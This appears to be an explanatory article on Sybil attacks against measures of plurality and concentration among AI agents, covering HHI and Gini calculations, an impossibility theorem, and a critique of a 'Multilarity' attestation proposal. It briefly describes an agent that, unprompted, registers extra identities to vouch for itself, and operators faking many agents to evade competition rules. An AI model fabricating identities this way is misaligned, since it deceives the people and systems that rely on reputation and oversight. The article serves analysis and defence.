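# Sybil attacks on measures of plurality among AI agents, and how to test whether agents are independent

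## Sybil attacks, AI agents and measures of plurality

A Sybil attack is an attempt to gain influence by presenting one participant as many. Examples include opening forty accounts to vote in an online poll and reviewing one's own goods under a dozen names. The attack works against any procedure that treats the number of participants as evidence. AI agents are AI systems that take actions or issue reports, usually language models with tools and instructions. Sybil attacks matter for them because one person or company can run thousands of agents, each under its own name. Plurality measures assess how many independent participants such a population has, or how evenly they share influence, and the common ones start from a list of names.

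### Where the term comes from

The term "Sybil attack" comes from research on peer-to-peer networks, in which strangers' computers store files and run calculations for one another. These networks guard against faulty or hostile machines by giving the same job to several machines. In *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper from Microsoft Research, Douceur described how one machine can defeat this protection by posing as several. He distinguished the entity, the actual participant, from the identity, the lasting label under which it appears to others. A computer that picks three identities to hold three copies of a file may have picked the same machine three times, in which case a single failure destroys every copy. The same attack defeats a network that splits private data among several machines so that none of them holds all of it. Douceur also argued that without a central authority to vouch for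 identities, the attack remains possible under any realistic conditions.

He credited the name to Brian Zill, also of Microsoft Research. The name alludes to *Sybil*, Flora Rheta Schreiber's book about a woman diagnosed with dissociative identity disorder.

An older word for a Sybil attack is "pseudospoofing". In *Accountability*, a chapter of a 2001 book on peer-to-peer systems, Dingledine, Freedman and Molnar used it for one person creating and secretly controlling many false identities, and traced it to the Cypherpunks, a mailing list about cryptography and privacy. There Detweiler (1993), in *on the CYPHERPUNKS, PSEUDOSPOOFING, and POISON*, had asked what assurance members had that the email addresses on the list belonged to different people. He wanted a rule that each member could have at most one anonymous identity, and no second "real" one. Eric Hughes, another member, answered, "That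 which can never be enforced should not be prohibited." Hughes was probably right about enforcement, but his answer gave readers of the list no way to tell how many people were talking.

### Where people count participants

Some blockchain organisations use quadratic voting, in which casting *n* votes costs *n*² units, to make strong preferences expensive to express. A voter who casts ten votes from one account pays 100 units, but pays only 10 by casting one vote from each of ten accounts. In *Toward Web 4.0*, a survey of AI agents on blockchains, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) regard this weakness as acute once agents can open accounts cheaply.

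Reputation scores count endorsements. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by Gradient Institute for the Australian government, outlines a scenario in which an agent registers four identities and uses three of them to report good dealings with the fourth. A buyer's agent that looks up the fourth identity finds three good reports, all from the agent it is checking.

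Corroboration has the same structure. An editor, or an agent writing a briefing, accepts a claim because three sources confirm it. In 1993, Detweiler feared that a few people could make a mailing list appear to agree on something, and that readers would then defer to a majority that did not exist.

The usual concern in markets is concentration, which a list of names can hide even if nobody cheats. Xia and colleagues found that one project, Virtuals Protocol, accounted for about 90 percent of the combined market value of 13 blockchain projects for AI agents with publicly listed tokens.

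Claims that no single AI system dominates can also mislead. A marketplace might truthfully report that no agent handles more than 1 percent of its orders, even though most of its agents run on one developer's model. Reid and colleagues call this model monoculture, and they think no single organisation can observe it once agents from many owners interact on the open internet.

### What an agent consists of

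Understanding how agents with different names can be the same participant requires knowing what an agent is made of. Reid and colleagues describe a language model inside two layers of ordinary software. The harness runs a loop in which the model plans a step, the software carries it out, and the outcome returns to the model as new input. The scaffold supplies tools, memory and access to outside services. A slightly different division, into six parts, is more useful for counting participants.

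The *model* does the planning. Few organisations train the most capable models, so agents from rival companies often run on the same one. The *instructions* set the agent's task and manner in plain language, and a supplier of ready-made customer-service agents may give every client nearly the same text. *Tools* are the programs and data feeds that the agent can call. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical community-run server that offers, say, a market data feed to agents at dozens of organisations. One tampered tool could reach all of these agents, even though their owners have no dealings with one another. *Hosting* is the machine or cloud account on which the agent runs, and a single account can hold many agents. *Credentials* are the keys, passwords and payment accounts with which the agent proves its identity, and one person can hold any number of them. The *operator*, which some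 sources call the "principal", is the person or organisation that can instruct, alter or stop the agent.

An identifier is the name, account, key, address or registry entry under which an agent appears to others. Anyone can create a new identifier and matching key without changing the agent's model, instructions, tools, hosting or operator.

Technical definitions of an agent do not always help here. Xia and colleagues define an agent by five items: a unique identifier, a set of keys, a set of declared capabilities, a reference to the underlying model, and a level of autonomy. The model reference can be opaque, and the definition does not include the operator. Two agents with different identifiers are therefore distinct even if everything else about them matches. This suits a blockchain, where the software has to match each transaction to an account, but it is a poor basis for deciding how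 many parties took part.

Agents can also be independent in one respect but not another. Two banks may use the same model under separate management, while one operator may rent models from three developers to look like three operators. A test of independence therefore needs to specify which kind it measures, such as whether the agents have different operators or different models.

### What changes when the participants are AI agents

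Douceur opened his paper with a line from Judith Donath, a researcher on online communities, who reported the claim that only "time and energy" limit how many personas a person can keep online. That was a real limit for people. Nick Szabo, in a message that Detweiler reposted, described how much work it took to keep up even one false name. Stray mail, shared files, traceable logins and habitual misspellings could all link the name to its author, and Szabo thought it practically impossible to keep an active pseudonym for long against a determined opponent.

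Software agents remove most of that limit. An operator can write one specification and start as many copies, or instances, as the computing budget allows, and each extra copy costs almost nothing to set up. Reid and colleagues report that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents.

The copies can also sound different from one another. Szabo had to watch for his own quirks of spelling, but an operator can change a language model's tone, spelling, professed background and opinions with a sentence in its instructions. The copies can even disagree. Eli Brandt, another Cypherpunk, knew of people who "took half a dozen sides in a discussion" under different names, and staged disagreement arguably hides a common operator better than agreement does. A reader who judges independence by whether the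 voices differ is therefore relying on something the operator controls, though the disguise may still leave traces, since the copies share a model and its habits.

The remaining difference is that an agent has no body. When Timothy May objected on the list to state registries of legal persons, Detweiler replied that birth certificates already were one. Checks that admit each human once work because a person has one birth, one face and one pair of irises, and cannot be in two rooms at once. A model is a file, and a running instance may last no longer than its task. An agent has no such feature to check, so a uniqueness check has to identify whoever is behind it. Reid and colleagues suggest giving each human at most one root credential and binding every agent to a human owner. The infrastructure for this is immature. Xia and colleagues reviewed 70 Ethereum standards and proposals and found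 none that guarantees unique identities in a way that resists Sybil attacks.

### Deliberate fabrication and innocent duplication

Agents are often duplicated with no intent to deceive. A coding assistant with a large job may split it among several worker agents and combine their results, and Reid and colleagues note that commercial products already do this. Another system might put one question to twenty copies of a model and take the majority answer. Each running copy has its own context, a record of what it has read and done, and Reid and colleagues treat each as a separate agent. This convention is sensible for engineers, but someone reading a log with twenty agent names could mistake them for twenty independent opinions. If the model has a blind spot, all twenty copies probably share it. Reid and colleagues observe that in a workforce of independently minded employees, no flaw is repeated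 identically in every member.

Agents can also be duplicated across companies without any intent to deceive. If two hundred shops buy the same customer-service agent from one supplier, those agents represent two hundred participants in a vote among shopkeepers. But if they are asked whether a certain invoice is a forgery, their two hundred answers may provide little more evidence than one.

Fabrication has a different purpose, which is to make others take the names for separate parties. Reid and colleagues give the example of a single firm that presents itself as many independent decision-makers to evade competition rules. An attacker can also take over other people's agents without creating any new names. Every name and registered owner is then genuine, but one hidden party directs the group.

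The border is not perfectly sharp. Reid and colleagues describe an agent that, without any person telling it to, starts registering extra identities to vouch for it because this raises its reputation. It seems right to class this as fabrication, since the extra identities work by misleading whoever checks them.

Twenty copies of one model count the same in a measure of plurality whether a fraudster or a careless engineer deployed them, but the operator's intent affects which evidence one can rely on. An operator with nothing to hide will usually disclose the duplication when asked, and ordinary logs will confirm it. An attacker will withhold or forge the logs, and will change the agents to pass any test whose workings are public.

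### Five measures on one set of shares

Suppose three agents handle 50, 30 and 20 percent of the orders in a small market, or shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain count | Number of participants | 3 |
| Largest share | Biggest single share | 0.50 |
| Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) | Sum of squared shares: 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 | 0.38 |
| Effective number | 1 divided by the HHI: 1 / 0.38 | 2.63 |
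| Gini coefficient | Sum of the gaps between all pairs of shares, divided by the number of participants: (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1) / 3 | 0.20 |

The plain count ignores size, so a participant with one order in a million counts as much as the market leader. The largest share doesn't reflect how the rest is divided. It would be 0.50 here whether the other half belonged to two rivals or two hundred. A common variant adds up the shares of a top group. Xia and colleagues cite research on blockchain organisations in which the top tenth of voters controlled 76.2 percent of the voting power.

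The HHI uses every share, and squaring gives the large ones more weight. The HHI of 0.38 is the probability that the same agent handled two orders drawn at random, if the first is put back before the second is drawn. The index equals 1 if one participant holds everything and falls to 1/*n* if *n* participants hold equal shares. Competition authorities generally write shares as percentages, so 0.38 becomes 3,800 out of a maximum of 10,000.

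The effective number converts the HHI into a number of participants. A value of 2.63 means the market is as concentrated as one with 2.63 equally sized participants. The effective number equals the actual number of participants when all shares are equal and is lower otherwise. For the 13 token projects, the 90 percent share alone contributes 0.81 to the HHI, so the effective number is about 1.2.

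The Gini coefficient, which comes from the study of income inequality, differs from the other measures because it describes only inequality among the listed participants, not how many there are. It is 0 when all shares are equal, and with three participants it can reach at most two thirds. Two equal participants score 0, as do a thousand equal participants and a monopolist who is alone on the list. A low Gini coefficient is therefore weak evidence of plurality unless it comes with a credible count.

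Each of these calculations takes the list of participants as given. If the aim were to count operators, and two of the three agents in the example had the same one, the correct shares might be 80 and 20 percent, with an effective number of 1.47. No one could tell this from the original three figures alone.

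## Why measures computed from identifiers fail

Suppose five operators run agents on a platform, each under one identifier. One operator performs 60 percent of all actions and the other four perform 10 percent each. The HHI is 0.36 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.40, the effective number is 2.5, and the Gini coefficient is 0.40. The large operator then registers more identifiers and spreads its actions evenly over them. Every measure changes, although the operator still performs 60 percent of the actions.

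The table below adds two measures common in blockchain research. Shannon entropy multiplies each share by the natural logarithm of its reciprocal and adds up the results. Raising *e* to the entropy gives a number of equal participants that is comparable with the effective number. *SoK* (Ovezik, Karakostas and colleagues, 2025), a review of how researchers measure decentralisation, defines the Nakamoto coefficient as the smallest number of participants who together hold more than half of a resource.

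| Large operator's identifiers | All identifiers | HHI | Effective number | Gini | Entropy as a number | Nakamoto coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.40 | 2.5 | 0.40 | 3.4 | 1 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| 60 | 64 | 0.046 | 21.7 | 0.34 | 39.8 | 15 |

With six identifiers, the large operator makes the platform appear to have ten equal participants. US competition agencies, as quoted by Ovezik and colleagues, class a market as highly concentrated if its HHI is above 2,500 and unconcentrated if it is below 1,500. Five extra registrations lower this platform's HHI from 4,000 to 1,000. The Nakamoto coefficient, which should be one in every row, is arguably the most dangerous figure to get wrong, because people use it to judge how many parties would have to collude to take control.

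The measures also differ in how far an operator can inflate them. The four small operators contribute 0.04 to the HHI however many identifiers the large one creates, so the effective number cannot exceed 25. Entropy has no such ceiling, and each tenfold increase in the large operator's identifiers multiplies the entropy-based number by about four. *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?* (2025) favours entropy over the Gini coefficient because the Gini is zero for a monopolist, but entropy is easier to inflate here than the HHI-based number.

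As the number of identifiers grows, the Gini coefficient falls from 0.40 to 0, rises to 0.34, and then approaches 0.40 again. Someone who reads 0.40 therefore cannot tell five operators with one identifier each from a dominant operator with a million identifiers.

### Errors in both directions

Splitting can make a population look less equal as well as more equal, so the observed Gini is not even a lower bound on the true one. *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues, 2026), which examines whether any inequality measure can cope with Sybils, shows this with a small example. Two actors hold 10 units each, so the Gini is 0. The second actor moves one unit to a new account, and the observed list becomes (10, 9, 1). The gaps between pairs are now 1, 9 and 8, for a sum of 18. Dividing that by the number of apparent participants times the total holdings, 3 × 20, gives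 a Gini of 0.30. The Gini rises because the new account is counted as a poor participant, although nobody has become poorer.

The HHI instead falls in this example, from 0.50 to 0.455, because splitting a holding always lowers the sum of squares. (Yaish and colleagues describe the rise as common to measures that fall when wealth moves from rich to poor, which seems too broad, since the HHI is one of those measures but falls here.) The observed HHI is therefore a lower bound on the true HHI, and the observed effective number is an upper bound on the true effective number, but only if no identifier serves several operators at once.

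Even an empty account can distort the Gini coefficient. Ovezik and colleagues compare holdings of 3, 2 and 1, which give a coefficient of 0.22, with holdings of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which give 0.42. An operator can nearly double the coefficient here by registering one account and leaving it empty. The empty account does not change the HHI.

People already publish such figures for AI agents. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) reports a Gini coefficient of 0.839 for activity on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, which it notes is higher than the income Gini of practically every country. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) reports 0.84 for Moltbook and 0.47 for Reddit. Both calculations use accounts as the unit.

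Accounts on Moltbook may not each have a separate operator. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) grouped agents whose names were identical apart from trailing numbers and common suffixes such as "bot". Of 22,020 agents, 6,823 (31 percent) fell into groups of three or more, the largest of which had 167 members named after "coalition_node". Names are only a rough guide to who runs an agent, since 125 agents shared the base name "Gpt", which unconnected owners could easily have chosen. But if many of these groups do have a single operator, the Gini across operators could be higher or lower than 0.84. Merging the busiest accounts would tend to raise it, while merging nearly silent ones would tend to lower it by leaving fewer low-activity participants.

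Counting the owners' accounts instead of the agents does not solve the problem, because anybody can create many owner accounts too. The same study found 18,651 owner accounts on Twitter (now X), of which 30.9 percent had no followers, though some of those probably belong to people who rarely post.

Lei and Lei (2026), in *Incentive Pathologies in a Live LLM Agent Arena*, audited AITRAP, a platform with 22 agent seats, each running a different language model and earning credits for reasoning steps. A public disclosure suggested that some seats belonged to the same entity, so they made a rare comparison, calculating concentration both with and without merging those seats. Merging raised the Gini coefficient from 0.577 to 0.625 and the share of the top four from 49.4 to 56.7 percent. The study is small, its first author created the platform, and the shared ownership is an assumption.

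Lei and Lei's error bars do not account for one operator holding several seats. They give a 95 percent interval of 0.41 to 0.72 for the Gini, which they obtained by drawing seats at random from the list thousands of times and recalculating. Because that procedure treats every seat as a separate participant, it would produce an equally narrow interval even if one operator held every seat.

### The impossibility theorem

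The theorems in *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* explain why trying a better formula fails. Yaish and colleagues imagine an onlooker, such as a tax auditor, who sees a list of identities and the wealth each one holds. The onlooker cannot see which actors are behind the identities, or what fraction of each actor's wealth is held under each identity. Each actor's fractions add up to 1, and every identity holds exactly what the actors put there, so splitting wealth among identities does not change the total. The same mathematics also applies to actions, orders or votes.

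They call a measure Sybil-proof if it gives the same value for the true holdings and for the observed ones, however the actors split their wealth. They then compare this requirement with four properties that economists usually want from an inequality measure:

- *Scale independence*: multiplying every holding by the same positive number changes nothing.
- *Population insensitivity*: duplicating the whole population changes nothing, so (5, 10) and (5, 10, 5, 10) are equally unequal.
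- *Symmetry*: the order of the list does not matter, so (5, 10) and (10, 5) are equally unequal.
- *The transfer principle*: moving wealth from a richer participant to a poorer one, by no more than half the gap between them, strictly lowers inequality.

The transfer principle comes closest to defining what inequality means, and no Sybil-proof measure satisfies it. A simple version of the proof uses one actor who owns everything, so the true list is (1). This actor can split into two identities and appear as (0.9, 0.1) or (0.5, 0.5). A Sybil-proof measure must give both lists the same value as (1). But moving 0.4 from the richer identity to the poorer one turns (0.9, 0.1) into (0.5, 0.5), so the transfer principle requires a strictly lower value for (0.5, 0.5).

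The conflict arises because (0.9, 0.1) could also describe two separate people, and the transfer would then make them more equal. The measure takes only the list as input, so its value must be the same in both cases.

Yaish and colleagues also tried a much weaker requirement, that a measure should be zero when all holdings are equal and above zero otherwise. No Sybil-proof measure can meet this requirement either. The list (5, 10) is unequal, so its value must be above zero, but the second actor can split its holdings equally between two identities and produce (5, 5, 5), whose value must be zero. A Sybil-proof measure would have to give both lists the same value.

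They then worked out which measures survive. Take any list and add it up. A single actor who held the total could have produced that list by splitting, so a Sybil-proof measure must give the list the same value as it gives the total standing alone. Two lists with the same total therefore get the same value, however different they look. Conversely, any measure that depends on the total alone is Sybil-proof, because splitting leaves the total unchanged. (The paper's formal definition also requires lists with different totals to get different values. Read literally, that would exclude constant measures, which the paper elsewhere counts as Sybil-proof.)

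For example, an operator cannot change the number of orders on a marketplace by adding names, but that number gives no information about how many operators there are.

If a Sybil-proof measure is also scale independent, it can't depend on the total either. Suppose one list adds up to 20 and another to 100. Multiplying every entry in the first list by 5 raises its total to 100 without changing the measure's value. The totals now match, so the measure must give both lists the same value. The same argument works for any two lists with positive totals. A measure that is both Sybil-proof and scale independent therefore gives every population the same value, whether it has one participant or a thousand.

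Population insensitivity leads to the same result. An actor with wealth *T* can split it into two holdings of *T*/2 without changing a Sybil-proof measure. A population-insensitive measure gives two holdings of *T*/2 the same value as one, so the value for *T* equals the value for *T*/2. Repeated halving takes the holding towards zero, so if the measure is continuous, its value for every *T* must equal its value at zero.

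A Sybil-proof measure must give the same value to every list of shares, because it depends only on the total and shares always add up to 1. The Gini coefficient fails this test because it is 0 when two holders have equal shares and 0.5 when one of the two holds everything. The HHI fails because it is 1 for one holder and 0.5 for two equal holders. Yaish and colleagues prove that the generalised entropy family also fails, including the Theil indices, two inequality measures derived from information theory. They do not list the Shannon entropy of shares, but it fails too, since it is 0 for one holder and log 2 for two equal holders. The effective number, the Nakamoto coefficient and the plain count of names all fail for the same reason.

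### How far the theorem reaches

Sybil-proofness requires a measure to keep exactly the same value after any split into any number of identities. Yaish and colleagues leave open what happens if the number of Sybils is limited or if an approximately correct answer is enough.

A limit on splitting would change little by itself. If a measure must stay the same whenever one holding is split into two, it must also stay the same under repeated splits, so it can depend only on the total. Tolerating some error is more promising. For the HHI, simple algebra gives a rough guarantee. An operator that splits a share *s* over *k* identifiers still contributes at least *s*²/*k* to the index. So if no operator has more than *k* identifiers, and no identifier serves several operators, the true effective number lies between the observed number divided by *k* and the observed number.

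In the opening example, an auditor who sees ten equal identifiers and knows that nobody has more than six can conclude that the effective number is between 1.7 and 10. The true value is 2.5. If the limit is 60 and the observed value is 21.7, the lower bound falls below 1, so the guarantee rules out no degree of concentration. The limit has to be small, and somebody has to enforce it, perhaps by charging for each identity (see "Testing for a shared operator"). Yaish and colleagues note that earlier empirical work found it hard to establish the parameters that such measures need.

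The theorem's other assumption is that the onlooker has only the list, so it does not apply to someone with evidence about which identities belong together. Bitcoin researchers, for example, treat several addresses as having one owner if a single transaction spends from all of them. Ovezik and colleagues grouped Bitcoin addresses using public information about their owners, and from 2016 onwards the HHI of holdings was visibly higher with grouping than without. Of the 20 measurement studies they classified, 13 apparently did not try to group identifiers, and Ovezik and colleagues think those studies probably overstate decentralisation.

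Yaish and colleagues point out two problems with grouping. Researchers often have no true answers to check their groupings against, and some cryptographic protocols let people create identities that nobody can link. Extra evidence does not always help, because the content of agents' reports cannot by itself reveal a common origin, as "Testing for shared evidence and correlated errors" explains. But the theorem does not rule out any of the tests in the following sections, because each uses something besides a list of names and amounts.

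### Influence in proportion to a scarce resource

One reply is that nobody needs to count participants if extra names bring no extra influence. A platform could give each account votes in proportion to something scarce, such as money on deposit or computing power. An operator with 60 percent of the deposits would then have 60 percent of the votes, whether it used one name or sixty.

Bitcoin works this way. Miners compete to add the next block of transactions to its ledger by guessing solutions to a puzzle, and each miner's chance of winning the reward equals its share of the total computing power. *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2019) compares this proportional rule with alternatives. The table applies these rules and one vote per account to the opening example, with voting weight in place of rewards and deposits in place of computing power.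 It shows the share of the votes held by the operator with 60 percent of the deposits.

| Rule for an account's votes | With 1 account | With 6 accounts | With 60 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 20% | 60% | 94% |
| Square root of its deposit | 38% | 60% | 83% |
| In proportion to its deposit | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Square of its deposit | 90% | 60% | 13% |

Like quadratic voting, the square-root rule favours small accounts and so rewards splitting. The squared rule punishes splitting but rewards pooling. The four small operators together get 10 percent of the votes if they act separately, and 31 percent if they pool their deposits in one account. Chen and colleagues proved that the proportional rule is the only one that never charges miners, always pays out the whole reward, does not depend on miners' names, gives no gain from splitting and meets a weak condition against gains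 from pooling. The proof assumes that miners care only about their average reward.

This works well for a vote, because the platform does not have to know who anyone is and the operator gains nothing by lying. It works less well when people treat the number of participants as evidence. A large deposit may give an agent's operator a reason to be careful, but it does not add observations.

Proportional influence does not show how many parties hold the resource, either. Suppose a platform's records list ten accounts with 10 percent of the deposits each. The votes are correctly weighted whether the accounts belong to ten operators, five, or one. The effective number of operators could be anything from 1 to 10, and any attempt to compute it from the accounts is again subject to the theorem. If six of the accounts belong to one operator, that operator wins every majority vote alone, while the public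 record shows six accounts in agreement.

People have reasons to split their holdings across accounts even when the extra accounts bring them no votes. Yaish and colleagues quote bitcoin.org, which advises users to take a new address for every payment to protect their privacy. They also describe people who open many accounts to collect the rewards that some platforms give to each new user. Splitting may also add no expense. *Impossibility of Full Decentralization in Permissionless Blockchains* (2019) defines the Sybil cost as the extra expense of one player running several nodes, compared with several players running one each. It was zero in every blockchain the paper's authors knew of that anyone could join.

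One name can also stand for many parties. A small Bitcoin miner might wait twenty years for a first reward, so miners join pools, which combine their computing power and share the proceeds. Chen and colleagues proved that if miners dislike risk, no rule that pays anything can ignore names, stay within its budget and remove the gains from both splitting and pooling. (Dividing each reward among all miners, instead of giving it to one winner, avoids the problem.) Ovezik and colleagues observe that a pool could be counted as one entity or as separate miners. The choice depends on whether one wants to know who selects the transactions or who could take their machines elsewhere. A list of pools may make the miners look more concentrated than they are, so even the HHI's one-sided guarantee can fail.

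Some networks allow each human only one account. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024) studied one such network in *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood*. They found that by May 2022, 23 entities, less than 0.6 percent of the network's distinct entities, controlled at least about 40 percent of the accounts and the distribution of about 48 percent of the rewards. The network's checks could distinguish humans from bots, but not people acting independently from people acting on somebody else's behalf.

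## Choosing which kind of independence to test

Suppose three banks, each in a different country, use four AI agents to assess a company that has asked them for a joint loan.

| Agent | Operator | Model | Data centre | Evidence the agent used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Northbank | X | 1 | The company's payment records |
| B | Northbank | Y | 2 | A credit-rating report |
| C | Southbank | Y | 1 | The same credit-rating report |
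| D | Eastbank | Y | 1 | The same credit-rating report |

If the agents vote on the terms of the loan, A and B should count as one participant, because Northbank can instruct both. But if the worry is that a single fault might disable every agent, A and B are the safest pair to rely on, since no other pair differs in both model and data centre. Southbank and Eastbank are separate parties and should each have a vote, but a flaw in model Y or a fire at data centre 1 would affect both of their agents, C and D. These two agents also based their reports on the same document.

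Whether two agents are independent therefore depends on what someone wants to decide with the answer.

### From decision to test

In the table below, a model's lineage is the chain of base models, training data and further training that produced it. An evidence root is an original observation or document that one or more reports derive from.

| Decision | What must be separate | Independent participants among A to D | Where to find the test |
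|---|---|---|---|
| Counting votes, endorsements or competitors | Operators | 3 | "Testing for a shared operator" |
| Guarding against a flaw in a model | Lineages | 2 | "Testing for shared training lineage" |
| Guarding against an outage or a compromised supplier | Infrastructure | 2 | "Testing for shared infrastructure" |
| Accepting a claim because several agents confirm it | Evidence roots | 2 | "Testing for shared evidence and correlated errors" |
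| Relying on agents to check one another | Operators and lineages, with no secret coordination | 2 | The operator and lineage tests, and "Testing behaviour under adversarial conditions" |

Each count is an upper limit, because the banks may have the same owner, models X and Y may descend from the same base model, one cloud company may run both data centres, and the rating agency may have seen the payment records.

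The row on votes assumes that the vote settles whose preferences prevail. If the four agents vote instead on whether the company will repay, separate operators are not enough, because B, C and D repeat one rating agency's opinion. The loan example adapts one from *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026), in which three analysts predict that a firm will default. Their agreement is good evidence if one has read the audited accounts, another has payment data from the firm's banks and the third has interviewed its suppliers. It is much weaker evidence if all three worked from the same credit-rating report, however different their arguments sound. Bara therefore counts agents, reports and evidence roots separately.

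Separate evidence may not be enough either if somebody wants to mislead. Chandra (2026), in *Multi-Source Corroboration for AI Agent Discovery*, proposes a way to compare what several registries report about an agent, because a single registry can withhold a record or give different observers different answers. Chandra warns that sources which share "an upstream feed, an operator, or an incentive" will corroborate one another's misinformation. For example, two banks that both profit if the loan goes ahead might both give overly optimistic reports from separate evidence, and no test of operator, lineage or infrastructure would connect them.

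Agents that check one another's work need at least two kinds of independence. For machine-run scientific journals, *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) recommends choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and recording each reviewer's assessment before the reviewers see one another's. Among the four agents, only A and C, or A and D, differ in both operator and model family.

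### Reilly's "locus" and the majority rule

*The Multilarity* (Reilly, 2026) appears to be the fullest written proposal for measuring independence among AI agents. "Multilarity" is Reilly's word for a future in which machine intelligence grows at superhuman speed but many separate participants hold it, unlike a "singularity", in which one self-improving system outgrows all others. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. It has little standing, since Reilly is its only author and the IETF has not endorsed it. It is dated 30 July 2026 and expires on 31 January 2027. It reports no measurements of any real population, and the figures in its sample record are only illustrations. It is still worth examining in detail because it sets out a unit, a set of indicators and a format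 for evidence in one place.

Reilly counts "loci", sites where someone exercises and retains a capability. Two deployments that share weights, a training corpus, a control plane (the system that manages them) and an operator are one locus, even if their hostnames, brands, system prompts or interfaces differ. This defeats the simplest Sybil attack, because forty renamed copies of one agent still count as one locus.

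For less obvious cases, Reilly counts two participants as distinct loci only if they differ in at least "a stated majority" of seven dimensions, which means at least four. The table applies this rule to two pairs of agents from the loan example, assuming that different developers trained models X and Y on different data.

| Dimension | A and B (both Northbank) | C and D (Southbank and Eastbank) |
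|---|---|---|
| Model lineage | Different | Same |
| Training corpus | Different | Same |
| Reinforcement history (further training by reward) | Different | Same |
| Control authority | Same | Different |
| Key custody | Same | Different |
| Operational jurisdiction | Same | Different |
| Physical substrate (the hardware) | Different | Same |
| Dimensions that differ | 4 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Result | Two loci | One locus |

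For a vote, both results are wrong. With one vote per locus, Northbank would have two of the three votes and could outvote the other two banks, which would share one. Counting the loci would not reveal the mistake, because there are also three operators.

An operator can also meet the rule cheaply. Three of the seven dimensions describe how a model was trained, so a company that rents a second model from another developer probably changes all three at once. It can change a fourth by renting hardware somewhere else.

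A stricter majority would not solve the problem. Northbank could hand B's keys to an outside custodian and run B from an office abroad. The two agents would then differ in six dimensions and share only control authority. A rule requiring differences in all seven would catch this, but it would also count any two rivals that operate in the same country as one.

The rule may also fail to produce a count. Suppose Northbank moves B to data centre 1. A and B now differ in three dimensions, as do B and C, so each pair is one locus. But A and C differ in six, so they are two. One could therefore defend counting A, B and C as either one locus or two.

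Reilly might reply that the majority rule is only the first of five conditions, all of which must hold. The others require evidence of where each capability came from, identities and decision authority that no other participant can seize, a way for every participant to leave, and interfaces that neither side can redefine alone. Northbank's agents arguably fail the condition on seizure, since Reilly's scheme counts organisations as participants and Northbank can take over either agent's decisions. This is a fair defence against a company that claims to meet the whole standard, but it does not correct the count of loci, because Reilly's concentration measure defines loci by the majority rule.

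A better rule would use a single dimension, chosen for the purpose at hand, to decide whether two agents count as one. In a vote, two agents with shared control authority should count as one, whatever else differs between them. When the purpose is protection against a flawed model, the same should apply to two agents with shared lineage. This means giving up a single list of loci that serves every purpose.

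### Reilly's indicators

Reilly defines four indicators and combines them in an index. The sample values come from his illustrative record.

| Indicator | Definition | Sample value |
|---|---|---|
| Capability concentration ratio (CCR) | Share of capability held by the largest locus | 0.41 |
| Lineage diversity (LD) | Effective number of lineages | 3.2 |
| Divergence half-life (DHL) | Time in which the behavioural distance between two loci falls by half | 210 days |
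| Absorption resistance (AR) | Fraction of participants that others cannot take over and that can leave | 0.63 |
| Multilarity index (MI) | Weighted sum of the four, from 0 to 1 | 0.58 |

The concentration ratio is the largest share held by any one locus, rather than by any one name. Because capability has no agreed unit, Reilly requires at least two stand-ins for it, such as test scores and the share of completed actions. This is sensible, but it does not correct a bad grouping. Suppose A and B each process 30 percent of loan applications, and C and D each process 20 percent. The majority rule treats C and D together as the largest locus, which gives a ratio of 0.40. In fact, Northbank processes 60 percent through A and B.

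Reilly illustrates lineage diversity with a market of dozens of vendors whose models all descend from two pretraining runs, so the value is close to two. Lineage diversity is probably the most useful of the indicators, because it is meant to answer one clear question. But his definition of lineage needs tightening because it includes control authority. Read literally, it would give every vendor in the example its own lineage.

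The divergence half-life measures how quickly agents converge. Developers may train on the same data, aim at the same benchmarks and learn from one another's outputs, so models that started out different may grow alike. With a half-life of 210 days and a steady rate of decay, a quarter of the original behavioural distance would remain after 420 days. This measure could give early warning of convergence, but Reilly does not specify how to measure behavioural distance, how to combine many pairs of agents, or what value to report for a pair that is growing apart.

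To measure absorption resistance, reviewers try to take over participants in a controlled setting instead of reading their policies (see "Testing behaviour under adversarial conditions"). The measure is weak because its denominator counts participants rather than loci. If four of ten participants pass, the value is 0.40. An operator can then raise it to 0.70 (14 of 20) by adding ten agents that resist outsiders but still obey the operator.

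The index is

MI = *w*₁(1 − CCR) + *w*₂ norm(LD) + *w*₃ norm(DHL) + *w*₄ AR

where "norm" converts a value to a scale from 0 to 1. The sample record uses weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. Concentration therefore contributes 0.3 × 0.59 = 0.177 and absorption resistance 0.2 × 0.63 = 0.126, which makes 0.303. The other 0.277 has to come from lineage diversity and the half-life, but Reilly gives no formula for converting either. Depending on the conversion, the same measurements could produce any index between about 0.30 and 0.80.

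Reilly himself is cautious about the index. He wants nobody to trust it without seeing its weights and components, and he sets no target value because a target would invite manipulation (see "Combining the tests into a reported number"). He also prefers a moderate index with high absorption resistance to a high index made up of participants that others could absorb at will.

### Attestation records and "plurality theater"

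An attestation is a signed statement that an agent has a particular property. Reilly's version, the Multilarity Attestation Record, gives each agent one identifier for itself and another for its locus, so a reader can see when two agents claim the same locus. It also lists the agent's lineage, the conditions the agent claims to meet, links to the evidence, who signed the record and when it expires.

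Anyone relying on such records has to check that nobody has altered or backdated them, that the signer is independent of the agent, that the records have not expired, and that loci with different identifiers are really different. The last check takes most of the effort. The record's lineage field covers only four of the seven dimensions, so information about key custody, jurisdiction and hardware has to come from the linked evidence.

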